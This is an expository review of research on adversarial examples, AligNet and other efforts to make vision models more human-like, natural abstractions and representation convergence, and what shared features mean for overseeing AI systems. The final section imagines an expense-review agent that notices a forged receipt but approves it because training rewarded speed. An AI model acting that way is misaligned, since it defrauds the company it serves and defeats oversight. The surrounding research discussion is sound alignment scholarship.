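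"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number calculated from a picture. Suppose the label *y* is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature *f* is *useful* if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, and *robust* if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture. Suppose a feature is +1 for 90% of dogs and −1 for the rest, and the reverse for cats, so its average is 0.8. If an attacker can move the feature by 1.5, the average falls to −0.7 and the feature points to the wrong animal. If the attacker can move it by only 0.1, the average falls to 0.7 and the feature is robust.

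To test whether networks learn useful features that are not robust, Ilyas and colleagues:

1. took a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and chose a new label, such as "cat";
2. changed the photograph slightly, so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat;
3. labelled it "cat", although people would still see a dog;
4. trained a new network only on pictures made this way;
5. tested the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

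The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and a simplified version of ImageNet. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

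If the changes had been meaningless noise, the new networks would have scored about 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row shows the stricter test, which used fixed labels. With random labels, the altered picture might contain a little visible evidence for the new label, and Gabriel Goh found that a network could gain a little accuracy this way. With fixed labels, every dog picture might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned what dogs visibly look like would call real dogs cats. The network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned patterns in the changes that also occur in real photographs.

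Ilyas and colleagues also created training images that mainly contained the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that resisted attacks fairly well, so a network's vulnerability depends on its training data as well as the training method.

Shared patterns could also explain why an attack on one network often fools others. Among five network designs, those that learned the most from the altered pictures were the easiest to fool with attacks built for the original network.

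Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built some adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular trained network. Training a network to use human features might therefore remove some of its weaknesses and leave others.

### Whether the changes affect people

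Adversarial changes can affect people too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) tested people who saw each picture only briefly. The changes might have made people less accurate simply by degrading the picture, so in one condition the researchers offered only two answers, both wrong. The changes still made people more likely to choose the answer the attacker had chosen.

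*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes a 2018 experiment in which adversarial perturbations lowered people's accuracy by about 10% when they saw the pictures for 60 to 70 milliseconds. Those attacks targeted several models at once and added a layer to each model that imitated the retina. The 2023 paper argues that neither step is necessary, because ordinary attacks also produce perturbations with features people can identify.

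Veerabadran and colleagues likewise conclude that subtle changes to images influence people as well as machines, so it is too strong to say that the patterns networks use mean nothing to people. But the effect on people is much weaker. The changes can nudge someone's choice between two wrong answers, whereas they can make a network confidently mistake an elephant for a clock.

### How AligNet works

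*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes AligNet, the most thoroughly tested attempt to make vision models more human-like. AligNet uses the odd-one-out task to teach models which objects people find alike. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat, apparently because of superficial features such as background colour and texture.

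AligNet uses the human answers in THINGS to train one model, the *teacher*, which then produces training data for the others. This avoids training large models directly on the human answers, which concern only 1,854 pictures. Large models trained on so few pictures memorise them and lose earlier skills.

The teacher is a large version of SigLIP. The researchers leave SigLIP itself unchanged and train only a small addition, which turns each representation *x* into *Wx* + *b*. A penalty keeps this change simple, so that pictures that were close neighbours tend to stay close. The researchers also want the teacher to be unsure where people disagree, so they use a statistical model to estimate the probability *p* that people would pick each picture. They then adjust *W* and *b* to bring the teacher's probabilities *q* closer to these, by reducing

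$$\sum p \,\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

If people would pick each of three pictures with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the teacher's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 0.085. It would be zero if the two sets of probabilities matched. After training, the teacher agreed with 61.7% of human choices, and the researchers estimated the noise ceiling at 66.7%.

Next, the researchers use the teacher's representations to sort the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters. They draw ten million trios, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's probabilities for each trio. The name AligNet refers to this generated dataset.

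Finally, the researchers fine-tune other models, the *students*, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. They can update all of the students' weights because a million varied photographs are much harder to memorise than 1,854.

### What changed, and how much was due to human data

The published gains are mostly relative improvements, which are hard to interpret without the starting scores. The largest relative gain on broad comparisons, such as an animal with a vehicle, was 93.5%, for a vision transformer called ViT-L. Its score rose from 35.5%, barely above chance, to 68.6%.

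Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) give the full scores in a preprint of the same work, along with scores for a control group of student models. The control students learned from the same teacher model before it was trained on human judgments.

| Student | Original training | Before | After, control | After, AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | Labelled images | 35.5% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
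| ViT-B | Labelled images | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| SigLIP | Captioned images | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

These scores come from a new set of human judgments called Levels. People agreed with each other 61.9% of the time on the broad comparisons. The models could exceed this because the researchers compared them with the majority choice of five people, which is more consistent than one person's choice.

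About two-thirds of ViT-L's gain didn't require human judgments, since the control student gained that much too. The human data mattered most clearly for DINOv2, because the control training made it worse. Gains were smaller when all three pictures came from the same category. In those cases, DINOv2 rose from 57.7% to 62.2%, while its predecessor DINOv1 stayed at 62.9%.

AligNet also improved performance on several tests of generalisation. Given one labelled example of each category, the students classified new pictures better than before in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did better when the training and test pictures showed different members of a category, such as Dalmatians in training and poodles in testing. Every student improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify.

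The human judgments account for only a small part of the one-example gains. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute most of the gains to the teacher and the training method, though AligNet still beat the control in 80 of 110 comparisons. Results on blurred, noisy or artistic pictures were mixed, and the SigLIP students got slightly worse.

The original training also mattered much more than AligNet did. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B scored 15.2% after AligNet. In another team's survey, ViT-B models scored 11.3% after ordinary training and 50% after CLIP's training on captioned images.

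Nobody altered the photographs in ImageNet-A to fool a model, though the dataset is sometimes called adversarial. Muttenthaler and colleagues do not report attacking the students with calculated changes of the kind Ilyas and colleagues used, so we can't tell from their results whether AligNet makes such attacks harder. They caution that matching people perfectly may not be desirable, because human judgments contain errors and contradictions and may differ between cultures.

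### Agreement from eight broad labels

A method published in May 2026 produces high agreement with people without training on any similarity judgments. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* starts from the representations of an existing network, such as CLIP, and finds the direction along which ImageNet photographs vary most. Splitting the photographs at the median gives two classes of roughly equal size, and splitting them along the next two directions as well gives eight. The researchers then train a new network from scratch to predict only which class a photograph belongs to.

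Networks trained on eight classes matched the geometry of human judgments from THINGS better than every other model tested, including CLIP, DINOv3 and networks with the same design trained on the usual 1,000 categories. Even an eight-class network trained on about 10,000 photographs, roughly 1% of the set, matched it better than the 1,000-category network trained on all of them.

The choice of classes affects how well models match humans. Classes based on raw pixels matched the brain poorly. The researchers also defined eight classes by hand, according to whether an object is natural or artificial, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. These matched human judgments better than 1,000 categories did, but not as well as the classes from CLIP.

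This result and AligNet's largest gains suggest that ordinary training neglects the broad groupings people use. However, the new networks learned indirectly from people, because CLIP was trained on human captions and the researchers chose the hand-made classes. The comparison also didn't include AligNet's student models, so we don't know which method produces closer agreement with people.

High agreement on THINGS also doesn't make these networks good at recognition in general. They learn to separate animals from vehicles, but their training doesn't reward them for telling a sparrow from a finch. The researchers suggest teaching broad distinctions first and finer ones later. They measured agreement with people and brains but didn't test robustness. Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan had reported in 2021 that training on broad labels made representations more robust.

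### Similarity that depends on context

AligNet gives each picture a fixed representation, so it can't reflect how context changes which objects people find alike. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When people also saw a deer, they picked the canoe, because the dog and cart pictures both contained animals.

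To model this, Born and colleagues make the similarity between pictures *i* and *j* depend on the context picture *c*:

$$s_{ij\,|\,c} = x_i^{\top} A_c\, x_j$$

*A*<sub>c</sub> is a table of weights that a small network calculates from the context. Suppose the only features are "animal" and "vehicle", with values of (1, 0) for the dog, (0, 1) for the canoe and (0.7, 0.7) for the cart. Without context, the cart's similarity to each of the other two is 0.7. If the deer doubles the weight of "animal" and halves the weight of "vehicle", the cart's similarity to the dog rises to 1.4 and its similarity to the canoe falls to 0.35.

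They tested this on about 126,000 human choices kept out of training. The table shows how often each model made the same choice as people.

| Model | No extra training | Extra training without context | Extra training with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT-B with AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |

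Context improved agreement in every case. It also reduced AligNet's advantage for SigLIP from 10 percentage points to 0.3, but the advantage for ViT-B remained large. The experiment has two weaknesses. Only one person answered each question, and the researchers built the trios from an earlier task in which people picked the two pictures most like a central one, so they had to assume that those two were also similar to each other. Like the experiment with broad labels, this one tested agreement, not robustness.

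### Whether more human-like models are more secure

Some earlier research suggested that vision models that agree more with people also resist attacks better. Hoak and colleagues tested this with 118 existing models. They measured each model's similarity to people and animals with Brain-Score, a library of 106 tests based on brain recordings, human behaviour and engineering tasks. They then attacked the models with AutoAttack, which combines four methods.

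In these models, average similarity to humans was a poor predictor of robustness to attack. The average match with brain recordings accounted for at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack, while the average match with human behaviour accounted for 7.1%, and only for the weakest attack. Under stronger attacks, many of the individual behavioural tests correlated negatively with robustness.

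A few individual tests predicted robustness much better, including tests of whether a model chooses shape over texture in cue-conflict images. A high score on these tests means that the model chose the shape, although Hoak and colleagues' conclusion describes them as measuring a preference for texture. Choosing shape may predict robustness because a model that ignores fine surface patterns gives an attacker less to exploit. However, with 106 tests, some of the strongest links could be due to chance, and comparing existing models can't show that increasing a model's preference for shape would make it more secure.

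Hoak and colleagues also left out seven models with a first stage designed to imitate early visual cortex, because AutoAttack couldn't run on them properly. These models had provided some of the earlier evidence that brain-like designs resist attacks, and the researchers suspect that weaker tests had overestimated their robustness.

Agreement with people and robustness to noise can even move in opposite directions. In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) followed one version of CLIP through training. Its agreement with people about how badly a distortion had damaged a picture peaked early and then declined, while noise harmed its accuracy less and less. The correlation between agreement and sensitivity to noise was 0.84, but both changed during training, so one need not have caused the other.

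How closely a model matches human perception depends largely on which kind of agreement researchers measure. *MAME* finds that people and models are well aligned on high-level image features but differ in low-level processing. AligNet mainly changes how a model groups objects, and its effects grow towards the later layers, so it may leave many low-level differences in place.

A more direct approach is to train models to use the parts of a picture that people use, as Fel and colleagues did in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022). *Adversarial alignment* (2023) applies this "harmonizing" to adversarial attacks, using a large collection of human data called ClickMe, and reports that it brings the attacks closer to human perception. If an attack has to change the parts of a picture that matter to people, a person looking at it has a better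 chance of noticing the attack, though the model isn't necessarily harder to fool.

### Whether people can predict a model's answers

Researchers have directly tested whether people can predict how ordinary networks will label images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people saw adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer would give. They did well above chance on most of the images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports such agreement between people and machines for handwritten digits, photographs, three-dimensional objects and pictures resembling television static, and concludes that people can anticipate how machines will classify images.

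*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this. It found that agreement between people and the networks was weak and varied greatly from person to person and image to image. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images, the answer options and other details, agreement fell almost to chance. So people may be able to guess a network's answer when the options make it easy, but this is poor evidence that they could foresee its errors in ordinary use.

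The published reports on the AligNet, broad-label and context experiments don't mention asking people to predict a model's errors, so these experiments can't show whether human-like training makes errors easier to predict. The closest evidence is a comparison between models' uncertainty and how long people took to answer the odd-one-out questions in Levels. On broad comparisons, the two had little or no correlation for the original models (−0.01 to 0.18), but the correlations were about 0.5 after AligNet training.

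A person might therefore be better at predicting which comparisons such a model will be uncertain about. But the odd-one-out task has no right answers, so the result covers shared uncertainty but not errors. If people and a model have trouble with the same cases, the model's mistakes could also be harder for people to correct, since bad suggestions about faces did the most harm on the pairs people already found hard.

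## The argument from vision to AI alignment

The vision research bears on AI alignment mainly through an argument about oversight, which means checking what an AI system does and correcting it:

1. People decide where to trust a model by testing it on some cases and guessing how it will behave on others.
2. Their guess assumes that the model uses the features they would use.
3. Where the model uses other features, it can pass the tests and later behave in ways nobody expected.
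4. A model that shared people's features would therefore be easier to oversee.

The horse classifier is a good example of this. Anyone who had seen it identify horses in test photographs would have expected it to do the same in photographs without copyright tags.

### How people guess from tests

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) provides some direct evidence about these guesses from language models. It measured how people generalise from a model's performance on one question to its performance on others. Their guesses were predictable but didn't match what the models could do. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

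People therefore do extrapolate, sometimes badly. It is less clear that they assume the model uses the same features they do. They might instead rely on its track record, as Carragher and Hancock's participants partly did with face recognition systems.

Some tests don't require us to assume anything about features. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate on further cases from the same source is below 0.1%, whatever features it uses. But this doesn't extend to cases from other sources. The horse classifier did well because its test photographs had the same tags as its training photographs. Assumptions about features matter most when people apply a test result to new conditions.

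The claim that different features can lead to surprises has the best support. People and CNNs were equally good at recognising blurred celebrities until Zhao and colleagues reversed the contrast, and Hancock's commercial systems matched faces across apparent changes of sex. However, these experiments don't show how often such surprises happen in ordinary use. Some unfamiliar features may also be reliable. For example, a network that identified people by their ears might surprise its users only when the ears were covered.

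The conclusion is plausible but almost untested. A model could rely on the same features as people and still combine them differently. The published reports on AligNet mention no test of whether people can predict its errors.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If capable models came to share people's concepts without special training, oversight might get easier as models improved. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued for this kind of convergence in his 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He uses *abstraction* to mean a summary of a system that keeps only the information relevant far away from the system. The hypothesis is that these summaries are much simpler than the systems they describe, that they are the concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same ones.

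The best argument that humans and machines rely on the same features starts with the physical world. When balls bounce around in a box, any small uncertainty about their positions grows until their exact positions become unpredictable, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Any person or machine predicting what the box will do later has to use these few quantities.

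*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* gives the speed of a sled as another example. Billions of things might affect it, but controlling about a dozen is enough to make it consistent. Wentworth argues that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does. Language provides further support, because people can learn a word's meaning from a few examples, which they could hardly do if every possible grouping of atoms were an equally likely meaning.

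Shared concepts matter for alignment because people care about things like trees, cars and other people, not the states of particles. If an AI system already had these concepts, its developers could refer to them instead of defining them in physical terms. On this view, a preference for texture over shape might be a limitation of particular models that better training would remove. Caption-trained models do well on visual anagrams, which fits this prediction, although those models also learned from human descriptions.

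Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one learner's concepts must translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable, Λ, is guaranteed to be translatable if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda) \qquad\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

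The equation on the left, called *mediation*, means that Λ explains everything the two observations have in common. The one on the right, called *redundancy*, means that either observation is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions for two distant parts of the gas. We can work out the temperature from either part, and once we know it, learning the details of one part doesn't help us predict the other.

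Bob's variable only has to satisfy mediation. If it does, it contains everything the two observations share, including Λ, so Bob can work out Λ from it. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that Alice can't be sure of a translation unless her variable meets both conditions, and that the results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

The theorem assumes that the two learners make the same predictions and divide the world into the same observations, but people and vision models may do neither. Suppose the observations are small patches of one photograph of a cat. The texture of its fur satisfies redundancy, because any patch of fur reveals it, but the cat's overall shape doesn't. If the observations are instead separate views of the whole cat, each view reveals much about its shape. A network trained on single photographs and a person who watches cats move could therefore rely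 on different concepts without contradicting the theorem.

Commenters on Wentworth's post raised other objections. One suggested that the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, while the concept of justice may also depend on human instincts and evolutionary history. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a reference island and track its position against the stars. Western anthropologists found this method very hard to understand, although they and the navigators lived in the same physical world.

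Wentworth replies that minds needn't all use the same abstractions. For example, people who have never seen snow won't have a concept of it. He claims that natural abstractions are distinct from one another, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow won't have slightly different ones. But a model could still use natural concepts that people lack. One commenter therefore separates a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a stronger "unique" one. If many sets of concepts are useful, people still have to check which ones a model has learned.

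*Natural Abstractions*, a critique by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions. A theorem about that description can't establish that real networks learn human concepts.

### Convergence between networks

A related hypothesis from interpretability research, called *universality*, is that different networks form similar internal features and connect them in similar ways. The clearest evidence is for simple features such as edge detectors, which appear in many vision networks and in animal brains.

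*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to whole representations and gives three reasons to expect them to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

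They also compared vision models with language models, using photographs and their captions. For each photograph, they found its *k* nearest neighbours in the vision model, then did the same for its caption in the language model:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of neighbours in common}}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models by scoring how many nearest neighbours a photograph and its caption share. If a horse photograph and its caption share two of their ten nearest neighbours, the score is 0.2. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the average score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or reflects major differences.

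Two papers from 2026 suggest that the agreement is more limited than it first appeared. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can score as more similar even if their representations are unrelated. Wider layers raise some scores by chance, and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers to choose the best match from. To correct for this, the team shuffled the items to break the link between photographs and captions, and measured how high the scores could get by chance. After this correction, the convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared, but significant agreement about which items were neighbours remained.

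In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even this remaining agreement concerns only broad categories. With 1,024 items to choose from, two models may both pick the only other car as a car's neighbour. With 15 million, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make. Increasing the set to 15 million items reduced agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbours from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

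### Why agreement between models is not agreement with people

Vision models agree closely with one another, but they may not rely on the same features as people. Several networks trained on the same horse photographs, for example, could all learn to identify horses by the copyright tag. They would then agree with one another but still behave in ways their users didn't expect.

Researchers have found this pattern in the errors that CNNs share and in adversarial examples, which often fool several networks but affect people much less. Muttenthaler and colleagues also cite research in which models that were better at recognizing objects often matched human judgments less well.

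Convergence between networks could also come from their developers' choices. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that imitate people, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats it as a further assumption to test that brains share the networks' representation. If brains do share it, whatever makes models more like one another should also make them more like brains.

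It is also unclear what the models are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on this question. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence but argues that the mathematics used by Huh and colleagues describes only which things tend to occur together in the data. A network could learn that horses and copyright tags occur together and still classify a tagged car as a horse. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly warns against mistaking a spurious correlation for genuine representation.

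Even if models and people agree on average, an overseer has to judge individual cases. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) notes that earlier research measured convergence over groups of items, and introduces a way to choose individual images that raise or lower agreement between vision and language models.

### Learning from a few examples

Human-like representations might also help a model learn what people want, because people can give it only so many examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, studied this with a simple theory. A teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is it closer to a cat or a car?" If the student disagrees with the teacher about a proportion ε of these comparisons, each answer conveys this much useful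 information, in bits:

$$C = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

A teacher's answer gives the student 0.53 bits of information if the two disagree 10% of the time, and none if they disagree half the time. If they disagree 90% of the time, the answer again gives 0.53 bits, because the student can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship between agreement and learning, in which both high and low agreement help.

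Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models against more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. They then gave the models between 1 and 80 labelled examples of each category in a new set of pictures. The models that agreed most with people learned far better than those with average agreement, and the models that agreed least also learned better than those in the middle. The models that agreed most also did better on unusual photographs, drawings and sketches, even after the researchers accounted for ordinary accuracy.

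The theory may not explain why the least human-like models did well. A model whose similarity judgments were unrelated to people's would disagree with them about half the time, which is the worst case in the theory. A model would have to disagree with people systematically to benefit from low agreement. The comparison also used existing models, so something else about the human-like ones might have helped them learn. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that agreement with people is often sufficient but not necessary for these benefits.

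### Learning human values

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested the link to alignment more directly, though with text instead of images. The researchers wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people how moral each action was and how similar the actions were. A simple learning program then repeatedly chose an action from a short list and received a reward based on that action's moral rating.

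The program used a language model's similarity scores to predict the value of actions it hadn't tried. With only one known action, and scores scaled so that an action's similarity to itself is 1, the prediction is

$$\text{predicted value} = \text{similarity to known action} \times \text{value of known action}$$

Suppose the program has learned that stealing sweets has a value of −2. If it represents shoplifting as very similar (0.9), it predicts a value of −1.8 for shoplifting and will probably avoid it. If it represents the two as unrelated (0.1), it predicts −0.2 and may have to try shoplifting to learn that people disapprove.

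The researchers gave the program 1,000 turns to learn about 25 of the actions, then tested it on the other 25. When its similarity scores were closer to people's, it earned higher rewards and took fewer immoral actions in both phases. Results were broadly similar for ten human values, including honesty and fairness. The exception was how difficult an action is. For difficulty, more human-like scores didn't significantly help with new actions, possibly because people differ in what they find difficult.

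In a separate simulation, the researchers gradually corrupted the similarity scores. Once the scores fell below a certain quality, using them was worse than learning about each action separately, so a poor representation can be worse than having none.

These results are good evidence that similarity judgments affect how quickly and safely a program learns, but they don't show that human-like vision would have the same benefit. People may judge two actions similar partly because both are wrong. If so, the similarity scores already contain some of the moral information the program needs. Wynn and colleagues say, however, that the benefit doesn't depend on a direct correlation between the similarity scores and that moral information. The ratings also came only from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

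### Objections to making models human-like

The program in this experiment learned human values because the researchers rewarded it for following them. If the researchers had rewarded it for the most harmful actions, the same similarity scores would probably have helped it find those actions faster. A model can therefore represent the world as people do and still pursue a goal they oppose. Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations "helpful (although not sufficient)" for learning values.

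Relying on the features people use may also limit what a model can do. Wynn and colleagues ran a control experiment that rewarded the program for the number of characters in an action's description, and human similarity judgments were not the best guide. More practical tasks may have the same problem. The best commercial face system that Hancock tested was far more accurate than people on difficult pairs of faces, and it might lose some of this advantage if it used only the features people use. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compare people and models that lack a shared representation to a 16th-century alchemist and a modern chemist. The chemist could communicate more easily by adopting the alchemist's concepts, but would then know less chemistry.

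Shared features can also mean shared blind spots. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a person who checks the decisions independently is wrong on 100 of them. The person will miss about five of the model's errors if the two sets of errors are unrelated, but all 50 if the person is wrong wherever the model is. Finding the same cases difficult might still prompt the person to be careful, but care doesn't help much if the person can't see the relevant difference.

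The features that make a model's errors easier to foresee can therefore make those errors harder to correct. It may be better for a model to use features that differ from people's but that people can still understand. Interpretability research could make this possible, but people still struggle to locate and name a model's internal features.

### From image classifiers to multimodal models and agents

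The results for face networks apply most directly to current face recognition systems, many of which still compare embeddings. The error rates may have changed, but accuracy on ordinary photographs still can't show which features a system uses.

Multimodal models, which process images together with text or other kinds of data, are harder to test because their answers also depend on the prompt. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model relies on the same features for every prompt. They also need to check whether the image affects the answer at all, as Chen and colleagues did with blank patches. Asking the model what it sees isn't enough.

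An *agent* takes a series of actions towards a goal, and those actions can change what it sees next. This creates a further problem, because an early mistake may lead the agent into situations its developers never tested. Wynn and colleagues' program also chose actions, but only from short lists of written descriptions, so we can learn little about this problem from it.

When an agent makes a mistake, developers also need to distinguish failures of perception from failures of motivation. Suppose an agent that reviews a company's expense claims approves a forged receipt. It may have missed an altered total because it relied on the position of a stamp, much as the horse classifier relied on a tag. Or it may have detected the alteration but approved the claim anyway, because training rewarded it for processing claims quickly. To find out, the developers could test whether it can identify altered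 totals when speed doesn't matter. If it can, making its vision more human-like is unlikely to solve the problem.
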